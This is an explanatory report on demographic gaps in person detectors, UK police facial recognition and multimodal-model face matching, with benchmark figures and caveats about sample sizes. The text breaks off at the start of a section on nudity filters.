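Before software can guess a person's gender or match a face, another model has to find the person in the picture. Driving software and security cameras also start by detecting people, usually by looking for whole bodies instead of faces. A detector's most serious error is to miss someone.

### Boxes, scores and missed people

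A detector returns a list of rectangles, or bounding boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. One-stage detectors do both at once, which is faster. YOLO, a popular family of one-stage detectors, divides the picture into a grid and predicts several boxes for each cell, with a probability for each label (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, *WIDER-FAIR*, 2026). Software then discards boxes that score below a threshold. A detector can therefore miss a person because no box covers them or because their box scored too low.

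To test a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. They measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box is the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to the left, the IoU is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.67. Many tests count a person as found if the IoU is at least 0.5, so this box would pass. With a stricter cut-off of 0.75, it would fail and the person would count as missed. Detection studies call the share of people found "recall" (the true positive rate) and the share missed the "miss rate" (the false negative rate).

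Later steps work only on the boxes they receive. Driving software predicts where each pedestrian will walk, but not where someone without a box will walk, unless radar, lidar or a later video frame picks them up. Missed detections can also distort research. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used the detector YOLO11 to find people in a huge collection of web images, and other models to label their perceived gender and race. If a detector misses one group more often, that group will look rarer in the labelled data than it is in the images. Google's image-labelling service similarly missed women more often than men in photographs of US politicians.

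### FACET: skin tone, hair and gender presentation

Researchers at Meta built *FACET* to test both detectors and classifiers. It has about 32,000 images of 50,000 people. Annotators sorted the people into 52 classes, such as nurse, guitarist and skateboarder, and recorded 13 attributes, such as hair type, age group and skin tone. The team chose candidate photographs by their captions and tags rather than with a detector or classifier, whose biases could have skewed the selection.

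Three annotators rated each person's skin tone on the Monk scale, and each had to choose at least two neighbouring tones. Each person therefore counts under several tones, which blurs the differences between neighbouring groups. The groups also differ greatly in size. The annotators judged about 67% of the people to look more stereotypically male and 21% more stereotypically female, and they judged 95 people to have an appearance outside the gender binary. Only 3% of people received the darkest tone.

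The main detection test used a Faster R-CNN pre-trained on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with labelled objects. At an IoU of 0.5, it found 98.4% of people with the lightest skin tone and 96.5% of those with the darkest, so it missed people with the darkest tone more than twice as often (3.5% against 1.6%). At an IoU of 0.75, recall was 85.0% for the lightest tone and 80.4% for the darkest. Another detector, DETR, missed fewer people and had smaller gaps in the same direction. At an IoU of 0.5, it missed 1.0% of people with the lightest tone and 1.8% of those with the darkest.

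The table shows the percentage of people Faster R-CNN detected, by hair type and skin tone. "Lighter" means tones 1 to 3 on the Monk scale, and "darker" means tones 8 to 10.

| Hair | Lighter, IoU 0.5 | Darker, IoU 0.5 | Lighter, IoU 0.75 | Darker, IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 99.0 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 77.5 |
| Dreadlocks | 97.9 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 85.7 |
| Coily | 98.2 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 80.9 |
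| Curly | 98.5 | 99.2 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Wavy | 98.6 | 99.1 | 85.5 | 84.8 |
| Straight | 98.4 | 99.1 | 84.8 | 85.6 |

At the looser cut-off, the detector found darker-skinned people slightly more often for every hair type except bald. The extra misses among people with the darkest skin therefore seem to come mostly from people who were bald or whose hair the annotators could not classify. For coily hair and dreadlocks, the detector usually found the person but placed the box less accurately if their skin was darker. There were probably few lighter-skinned people with dreadlocks, so the 9-point gap for that hair type is less certain.

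Gender presentation had a similar pattern. Recall at 0.5 was almost identical for people who looked more stereotypically male (97.8%) and female (97.9%), but at 0.75 it was 83.1% for the male group and 80.7% for the female group. For people outside the binary, recall at 0.75 was 76.8%, about six points below the male group. That group had only 95 people, so the gap amounts to roughly six individuals.

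The gender labels also contain errors. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* found that several models' predictions differed from the labels for 10% to 13% of people, and after inspecting examples it estimated that about 10% of the labels were wrong. Some of the differences could come from mistakes that the models share. Random label errors mix the groups and make a real gap look smaller.

Classification gaps were larger than detection gaps. Used zero-shot, CLIP correctly recognised dancers more often when they looked more stereotypically female than when they looked more stereotypically male, by 21.7 percentage points. The gap ran in the same direction for reporters (16.0 points) and nurses (12.9), and in the opposite direction for gardeners (16.4), craftsmen (13.6) and labourers (10.3). Several of these gaps follow job stereotypes, but others do not, such as the 5.1-point gap in favour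 of climbers who looked more stereotypically female. The model has to choose among the classes, so a male nurse classified as a doctor counts as a missed nurse.

Age had no consistent effect on the recall of Detic, which detects whatever objects the user names in text. Averaged over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, its recall was 45.4% for backpackers who looked under 25 and 29.8% for those who looked over 65. For trumpeters, it was 22.8% for the youngest group and 38.4% for the oldest.

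### Pedestrians: skin tone, age and darkness

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) first drew attention to skin tone in pedestrian detection. It tested eight detectors pre-trained on COCO, using street photographs from BDD100K, a US driving dataset, with pedestrians labelled as lighter-skinned (Fitzpatrick types I to III) or darker-skinned (IV to VI). Nearly all of the gap between the two groups came from how accurately the detectors placed the box around each person. For a car, a badly placed box is less dangerous than no box, though it may still distort the estimate of where the person is.

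Average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned and 55.9% for darker-skinned pedestrians with a cut-off of 0.75, and 92.0% and 91.4% with a cut-off of 0.5. The gap at 0.75 remained when Wilson and colleagues removed people who were partly hidden, and it also appeared in daytime images alone.

The test set had only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. The researchers calculated that a score for that group could be off by 17 percentage points, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. The gap had the same direction in all eight models, but they were all tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so this consistency does little to rule out chance.

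Wilson and colleagues also trained a detector on BDD100K, which has about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians as darker-skinned ones. When they tripled the weight of errors on darker-skinned people during training, average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.75 rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for them and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed only slightly, from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

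*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pre-trained detectors using the same project's larger set of skin-tone labels, which covers 3,513 pedestrians, and a cut-off of 0.5. On average, the detectors missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned and 29.7% of darker-skinned people, a difference that was not statistically significant. This agrees with the earlier result at the same cut-off.

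But the average combines two opposite patterns. Four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and three of those gaps were significant. Three of the four detectors built specifically for pedestrians missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but none of those gaps was significant.

The gap for children was far larger. Li and colleagues labelled pedestrians' apparent age and gender in BDD100K and three sets of European street images. The table gives the eight detectors' average miss rate in per cent. Only BDD100K had skin-tone labels, so the absolute miss rates in the skin-tone rows cannot be compared with those in the other rows.

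| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Men | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Darker-skinned people | 27.2 | 44.0 |

Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. The gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, even though the data had only 591 children and 19,524 adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) tested older methods, the 24 best performers on a standard pedestrian benchmark. All of them missed children more often than adults, but the gender differences were not significant.

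The most likely cause is size, since children take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance. Li and colleagues found that both children and undetected pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. They did not compare children with adults whose boxes were equally small, so part of the gap could have another cause, such as a shortage of children in the training data.

Darkness affected detection more than skin tone did. At night, miss rates rose for every group, and all eight detectors missed women more often than men, six of them significantly. This gender gap was almost absent by day. The study does not explain the gap. It also does not show how often a car would fail to stop, because the tests used single camera images and research detectors designed in 2021 or earlier.

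Whether newer detectors find a pedestrian still depends on what the person is doing and how much of the body is visible. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12. Hiding the lower-body joints, as a parked car often does, reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body.

Some groups appear in too few images for researchers to measure a gap well. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues labelled more than 90,000 people in six widely used driving datasets and found that children and wheelchair users were extremely under-represented (*Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, 2023). A detector could do badly on wheelchair users and its score on these datasets would change little.

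### FHIBE: consent and self-description

The driving datasets and *FACET* rely on annotators' guesses about people who never agreed to take part. Sony AI, Sony's research arm, created the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to avoid both the guesswork and the lack of consent. Xiang and colleagues described it in *Nature* in November 2025 and used it to test CLIP's gender labels. The dataset's 1,981 participants come from 81 countries and areas.

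For Sony's FHIBE benchmark, three data vendors recruited adults to submit photographs of themselves, including ones they had taken years earlier. Participants signed consent forms that explained how others would use their images and personal data. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. If they do, Sony removes their images and tries to find similar replacements. The vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that. To avoid pressure on participants, Sony told vendors not to reward people for recruiting others.

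Participants described their own demographic details, hair and pose. Annotators added labels that needed consistent measurement, such as body outlines, head pose and the positions of joints and facial features. Sony used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as licence plates, and staff checked the results by hand.

Xiang and colleagues tested pre-trained models on eight tasks, including detecting people and faces, estimating pose and checking whether two faces match. The person detectors included Faster R-CNN and DETR, the two designs in the *FACET* tests. Across the tasks, people aged 50 or over, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often among the groups for which the models performed worst, while people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry were more often among those for which they performed best.

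Individual models could depart from this pattern completely. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with skin type II, whereas another, MTCNN, did best on women of African ancestry with the same skin type and worst on European men with type IV. Here "men" means people who use he/him pronouns, and "women" means people who use she/her pronouns.

Training data can produce such differences. Moussi and colleagues trained a version of YOLO on 16,256 images and found notably lower recall for Black faces. When they excluded one ethnic group at a time from the training data, the disparity increased most without Black people. One annotator assigned all the ethnicity labels, and about 71% of the faces were white.

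FHIBE's detailed labels helped Xiang and colleagues look for causes beyond the demographic groups themselves:

- Models that divide a face into parts did worse on older people, largely because they handled grey or white facial hair badly.
- Face-matching models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, whose hairstyles varied more between pictures. Xiang and colleagues suggest making models cope better with changes of hairstyle, which would not require collecting more photographs of women.
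- Person detectors did better when more of the body's joints and other landmarks were visible.

On FHIBE, person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin, the reverse of the *FACET* result. When Xiang and colleagues considered only images in which most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference by skin tone for Faster R-CNN, so the gap on FHIBE seems to come mainly from images in which part of the body is hidden.

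That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A smaller set of images makes any difference harder to detect, and the analysis explains the gap on FHIBE but not why the gap is reversed on FACET. Testing why the two differ would require equally detailed labels for both sets of photographs. Until then, neither result supports a general claim that person detectors work better for one skin tone.

Xiang and colleagues also tested BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images. They asked it what crime the person in each image had committed, although the images showed no crime. It gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin.

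### The price of consent

Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images for FHIBE, or $10.75 each, but kept only 10,318, so each usable image cost about $30. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost around $450,000 more, which raises the cost per usable image to about $74. That excludes the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. By comparison, GeoDE, a dataset of objects without human subjects, cost $1.08 per image.

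Sony rejected 5,855 images because of problems with consent or copyright forms and another 3,848 because it suspected that the person submitting them was not the person pictured. Higher pay for hard-to-recruit groups may have encouraged people to submit pictures of others. The suspicious images more often showed older and lighter-skinned people, so removing them also changed the make-up of the dataset. Staff then checked 400 of the remaining participants by hand and removed 14 (3.5%) whose pictures they found online. This rate suggests that a few dozen doubtful cases remain among the participants they did not check.

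The high cost limits size. With images grouped by gender, age and skin tone, the median group has 42 images in FHIBE and 284 in FACET. FHIBE's advantages are its self-reported labels and its coverage of places that other datasets neglect. About 45% of its images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, compared with an estimated 3% and 50% for FACET. Neither mix matches the world's population, so overall accuracy on either benchmark would not represent accuracy for people in general. Comparisons between groups depend less on the mix, if each group is large enough and the photographs are similar across groups.

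FHIBE's photographs are also less varied than FACET's. Sony required clear pictures with at least the head visible, and the subjects tend to stand near the centre of the frame. On a measure of visual diversity, FHIBE scored 70 and FACET 94, while two earlier consent-based datasets scored 29 and 42. Models did better on FHIBE than on web-scraped datasets for many tasks, so they may make more errors in crowded or badly lit scenes than their FHIBE results indicate.

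Datasets built without consent also have practical problems. Xiang and colleagues reviewed 27 other datasets and found that the creators had withdrawn seven, which makes results on those seven hard to repeat. Legal and ethical risks may also discourage testing. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* reports that some developers chose not to check for bias because they had no responsible way to do it. Sony gives no figure for how common that choice is, and it has an interest in promoting its own benchmark.

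Once a dataset is public, its creators have limited control over it. FACET's terms prohibit training on its annotations, yet *RESFL* (2025) used the benchmark to train detectors. FHIBE's terms allow only bias testing and mitigation, and require users to delete the images of anyone who withdraws. Sony can notify users of a withdrawal, but it depends on them to comply.

Consent requirements also limit who can appear in a benchmark. FHIBE includes only adults, so it cannot be used to measure the gap between children and adults, which is the largest gap in the pedestrian studies. Street datasets include children because car-mounted cameras record everyone in view without their consent.

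## Police face search in the United Kingdom

UK police photograph people they detain at a police station, who have no choice about it. About 19 million of these custody images are in the Police National Database (PND), which forces across the country share. Police can search the images for the face of an unknown suspect recorded by a camera. They run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search software. The software uses a matching algorithm from the German company Cognitec.

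*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the test by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The laboratory ran the test for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, which published the results in December 2025.

### Candidate lists and thresholds

Police face search software compares one image, called the probe, with every image in the database, whereas software that unlocks a phone compares only two faces. The search returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, ranked by score. A trained operator then decides whether any of them could be the suspect's.

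Police can limit how many faces a search lists, and they can set a similarity threshold for including a face. Without a threshold, every search produces a full list, even if the suspect is not in the database and everyone listed is the wrong person. A threshold allows the list to be short or empty, but a high one may also remove the right person.

The laboratory measured two rates:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in the database.
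- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return at least one face above the threshold when the person is not in the database.

The false positive rate is the share of searches that return at least one false match, so it rises with the size of the database. Suppose any two strangers' images have a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A search of 180,000 images then has about a 16% chance of returning at least one false match. If the chance per image is ten times as high for another group, a search for someone in that group has about an 83% chance, which is five times as high.

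### The laboratory's results

The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The volunteers stated their own gender and ethnicity. The laboratory put a custody-style photograph of each volunteer in a database with about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 for each combination of gender (female or male) and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white). It then searched the database using other pictures of the volunteers, including selfies and smartphone photographs. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's custody-style photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

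With no threshold, the right person was the top match in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so the results could hardly differ between groups. They differed widely when the person was missing from the database. The table gives percentages of searches at five thresholds.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches, everyone | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 91.9 |
| False positives, everyone | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
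| False positives, Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| False positives, Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| False positives, Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| False positives, Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| False positives, white women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| False positives, white men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a Black man and 0.1% for a white woman. Gender Shades also found the most errors for darker-skinned women, although it tested gender classification. At the 0.8 threshold, the false positive rate was 0.1% for people over 41 and between 2.2% and 5.2% for the younger age groups.

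News reports said that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio is very uncertain. The test had 82 white women, which implies about 800 searches without a true match, so their rate of 0.1% probably means a single false match. The rate for Black women comes from only 60 people, and given the laboratory's standard error of 2.6 percentage points, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. Lower thresholds produce more false matches and so give steadier ratios, about 12 to 1 at a threshold of 0.75 and 5 to 1 at 0.7. The gap is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on the threshold.

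Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false positives, but correct matches fell from 99.0% to 91.9%, and the fall was uneven across groups. Of the volunteers who were in the database, the software found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people, and only 83.0% of Black men. At 0.8, all these figures were close to 99%. A police force that chose 0.9 would wrongly list fewer people of every group, but it would miss more suspects, and would miss Black suspects at the highest rate.

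The intermediate setting of 0.85 looks like a good compromise, with 97.4% correct matches and 0.2% false positives. The laboratory judged the remaining gaps in false positives too small to test for significance. But its probe images were sharp, well exposed and mostly taken from the front. Police often search with CCTV frames, and the laboratory warned that scores change with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold.

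The national database also has about 100 times as many images as the test set, so the same threshold would probably produce more false matches. Its demographic make-up will differ too. If it resembled recent arrests in England and Wales, about 1% of its images would show Black women and 69% white men. A search would then cover about 6 times as many images of Black women as the test did, and over 400 times as many of white men. That would probably narrow the gap in false positives between those two groups, though nobody has published a test on the full database.

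### Who is searched for and who is in the database

A false match can harm people whose custody images are already in the database, but not the unknown person in the probe image, who may even benefit if police pursue someone else. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so many of them come from the groups police search for most often.

To separate this effect from the algorithm's bias, the laboratory looked at the top-ranked candidate in searches with no true match. It first gave each group an equal share of the searches, then weighted them to follow police arrest figures. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.7 and each group's share of those arrests, all as percentages.

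| Group | False top candidates, equal searches | False top candidates, searches like arrests | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 37 | 9 | 1 |
| Black men | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| Asian women | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Asian men | 19 | 27 | 7 |
| White women | 8 | 14 | 13 |
| White men | 4 | 29 | 69 |

When each demographic group was searched for equally often, Black women made up 37% of the false candidates and white men 4%. When the demographic mix of searches matched that of arrests, white men became the largest group of false candidates. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that who the police search for can affect the mix of false candidates more than algorithmic bias does.

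The algorithm's bias still matters when a threshold is applied, as a comparison with arrest figures shows. With a threshold, white men accounted for 29% of false candidates but 69% of arrests, while Asian men accounted for 27% of false candidates but 7% of arrests. Without a threshold, the shares of false candidates were closer to the arrest figures, at 47% for white men and 19% for Asian men. A higher threshold therefore makes the false candidates less representative of the people arrested, even though it reduces their number in every group.

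The database includes people whom no court has convicted. According to Computer Weekly, the High Court ruled in 2012 that keeping custody images in the database was unlawful, partly because police treated unconvicted people the same as convicted ones. The UK's biometrics commissioner found in a report covering 2023–24 that forces were still keeping and using images of people they had arrested but never charged. An arrest that does not lead to a conviction can therefore expose someone to false matches for years. Groups that police arrest more often are more exposed to this risk, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for every group.

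### Police chiefs raise the threshold, then lower it

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold for a possible match. According to its own documents, the change greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained they were getting fewer leads. The NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

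The drop to 14% does not show how many useful leads police lost, because a "possible match" can be wrong. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed only about 7% of the correct matches, but the NPCC's change cut the searches with a result by three-quarters. This is probably both because many of the lost results were wrong and because the poor quality of police images gives even correct matches low scores. The published figures do not show how much each contributed.

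Scottish figures suggest that few searches lead to an identification. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* records 81 positive results from 4,006 searches, or about 2%. These figures combine searches of the Police National Database (PND) and a separate database used in child abuse investigations, so the 2% is only a rough estimate for the PND. Many searches fail because the suspect is not in the database.

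The Home Office and the NPCC would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office said that, at the operational setting, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. The false positive rate for Black women in that test was 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8 and 71.6% at 0.7. The Home Office's description of the problem as arising in "a limited set of circumstances" is hard to reconcile with those figures.

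A chief constable, not the Home Office, sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the NPCC, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. The chief constable has to weigh fairness against the need to find suspects who are in the database. The Wilding and Boffey article quotes Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, who objected that convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights.

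### The Home Office's reply and the replacement algorithm

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions. A trained operator checks the candidates, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. Both must treat the match as intelligence and look for other evidence before they act. Police also reissued their guidance and training after the test.

The laboratory did not test these checks, so its figures measure how often the software suggests the wrong person, not how often police investigate one. As of November 2025, the NPCC's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from PND searches. But they would include only arrests that forces had reported, and nobody knows how many people police questioned and then ruled out. The visual check is also hard, because the software has already selected the faces most like the suspect's.

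The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMICFRS), to examine how the checks work. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's November 2026 findings. In the year to March 2026, police ran 291,341 searches of stored images, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied too heavily on a possible match without enough further checks. Police also did not always record their searches, which makes it hard to find out later why someone became a suspect.

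Other watchdogs objected to the delay in disclosing the bias. Ministers had known since October 2024, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of it only shortly before publication. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police, in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. It added that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

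The government's longer-term answer is a new algorithm from the company Idemia. A companion document, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's Idemia tests, reports that the algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant differences between groups. The summary gives no error rates and does not specify which settings police will use.

The choice of setting matters because Cognitec's algorithm also has a setting that produced no false positives for any group in the test. But that setting finds fewer correct matches, and police rejected a stricter threshold for much the same reason. Idemia's algorithm will be an improvement if it stays accurate on CCTV images at a fair setting and police keep that setting when it produces fewer leads.

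The new algorithm is not yet in general use. In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational tests early in 2026, but in March a minister said they were still months away. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says forces will be able to adopt the algorithm from 2027. It also calls the algorithm "without bias", a stronger claim than the earlier finding that it shows no significant differences at some settings.

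### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city about 100 miles away that he had never visited, and held him for nearly ten hours. Wilding and Booth describe how the facial recognition software and the officers each contributed to the arrest in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

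The software matched CCTV footage of the burglar with Choudhury's custody image. Police had that image because they wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action. His similarity score, the threshold and the other faces on the candidate list are not public, so it is unclear whether he was a strong match or one of many weak ones.

The age of the custody image may have contributed to the error. Choudhury says the burglar looked about 18 and had no beard, while he has a beard and looks about ten years older. Choudhury was around 21 when police took the image, so it may have resembled the burglar more closely than he did in 2026.

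Thames Valley Police officers then decided to arrest him. The force said that the investigating officers had judged for themselves that he matched the man in the footage. It apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful or influenced by racial profiling. Choudhury said he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. He also said that the officers who came to interview him told him they knew from the pictures that he was not the suspect. Neither he nor the force mentioned any other evidence tying him to the burglary, although Home Office rules require officers to look for such evidence before acting on a match.

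The force also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The laboratory's results make that plausible, since the false positive rate at 0.8 was 5.3% for Asian men and zero for white men. But error rates cannot show what caused a single mistake, and a fairer algorithm might have returned the same face. The human check should have caught the error whatever its cause. Choudhury has filed a complaint and is claiming damages.

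### Live cameras in Essex

Unlike a PND search, live face recognition uses cameras on a van or a post to scan everyone who passes and compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system alerts an officer. False matches affect passers-by, who need not have a custody image. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, took the Metropolitan Police to court after its cameras misidentified him. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

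Essex Police commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge to test its cameras during real deployments in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past the camera vans. The system recognised about half of those on the watchlist. It correctly identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than people from other ethnic groups.

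The result matters for fairness even though nobody in that comparison received a wrong label. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, pointed out that a wanted person who walks past the cameras is more likely to be caught if they are Black. Under equal opportunity, the definition of fairness that requires equal true positive rates, this would be bias, because the cameras miss wanted people from other groups more often.

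False matches were rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, while Black people made up a quarter of the participants. If every participant had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The researchers considered chance alone an unlikely explanation, but with only six errors, a single different outcome would have weakened the pattern considerably.

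The National Physical Laboratory had tested the same technology, made by Corsight, and reached a more reassuring conclusion. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that differences between groups were not statistically significant at thresholds of 55 and 63. The laboratory also considered a lower threshold of 50, but the summary does not include a similar finding for it.

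The two studies partly agree. As Wilding and Booth note, the laboratory study also found that the system recognised Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference could have been due to chance. The street test found a statistically significant gap in the same direction. The test conditions also differed, and lighting, movement and the angle of the face all affect a live camera. Experts suggested that the algorithm might have been trained on too many Black faces, and that different settings could correct the imbalance. No one has publicly confirmed either suggestion.

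In March 2026, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* disclosed that Essex Police had paused its cameras because of possible accuracy and bias problems. The force said it had worked with the software provider to review the results and seek an update, and had then commissioned further academic assessment. By the time the pause became public, it had revised its policies and procedures and said it was confident it could resume. It did not say which setting or rule it had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap has narrowed.

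The government still strongly supports live cameras. The Home Office credits those in London with more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025. It plans a law that requires independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The ICO has audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

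### NIST's tests and multimodal language models

Gaps like those in the PND test are common in face recognition, but their size depends on the algorithm, as NIST's 2019 tests showed. Vendors have released many new algorithms since then. In September, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that different algorithms led the rankings but that the differences between groups remained.

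A system with high overall accuracy can still have large gaps in error rates between demographic groups. According to a Federation of American Scientists figure cited by CaraComp, the top-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This ratio measures the widest gap, and such ratios become very large when the lower rate is close to zero. It gives little indication of how often the system errs for most people.

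Dedicated face recognition systems learn from large collections of faces labelled by identity. Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, learn to answer many kinds of questions about pictures, and developers are starting to try them for comparing faces. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model two faces and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the faces were to belong to the same person. They excluded one model from the analysis because it gave only two different scores.

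The researchers measured accuracy by the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The best model, FaceLLM-8B, was the only one fine-tuned for faces. Its equal error rate was 5.1% on IJB-C, a standard face benchmark, and 29.5% on RFW, a benchmark built to compare four ethnic groups. The other models did worse, and some did little better than guessing. IJB-C is easier for these models because it has an average of about 20 images or video frames per person, while RFW has fewer than 4, and the researchers averaged the scores over all the pairs.

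On IJB-C, white people had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight remaining models, unlike the usual pattern for dedicated systems. The gaps between groups were larger on RFW. Across the study, the group with the worst results varied by model and dataset, so a developer could not assume that a model fair on one dataset would be fair on another.

The IJB-C result needs some caution because the sample had 5,000 comparisons between white faces but only 670 to 800 within each of the other three groups. Chance therefore affects the results for those three groups more. Calculating an equal error rate for each group also requires a separate threshold for each, which few working systems have, so the rates show how well a model can tell people in a group apart but not which group would suffer the most false matches in use.

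Öztürk and colleagues therefore also compared false match rates at a shared threshold, and found that the models' ranking depended on the fairness measure. On IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B had the smallest absolute gap between ethnic groups, at 2 percentage points. Its Gini coefficient, which measures relative inequality and is 0 when all groups have the same rate, was 0.092. Qwen2-VL-2B had an equal error rate of 33.7%, but it looked fairer by this measure, at 0.059, because it made false matches at a similarly high rate for every group.

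## Nudity filters, women's bodies and body size

Social media platforms use image classifiers to find nudity and pornography, and so do people who build training datasets and image generators. Such content is usually called "not safe for work", or NSFW. Some commercial tools also score "raciness", meaning how sexually suggestive a picture is. A false positive is a harmless picture that the filter flags. The platform may then remove the post, show it to far fewer people or eventually close the account of the person who posted it.

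### From labelled pictures to removed posts

Developers usually train a nudity filter on pictures that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. The filter, a neural network, learns to reproduce these labels and gives each new picture a score, often between 0 and 1. Nobody programs a definition of nudity into it, so it may rely on any feature that separated the two sets of training pictures. If the pornography in the training set mostly shows women and the harmless pictures show a mix of people, a woman's face may be enough to raise the score.

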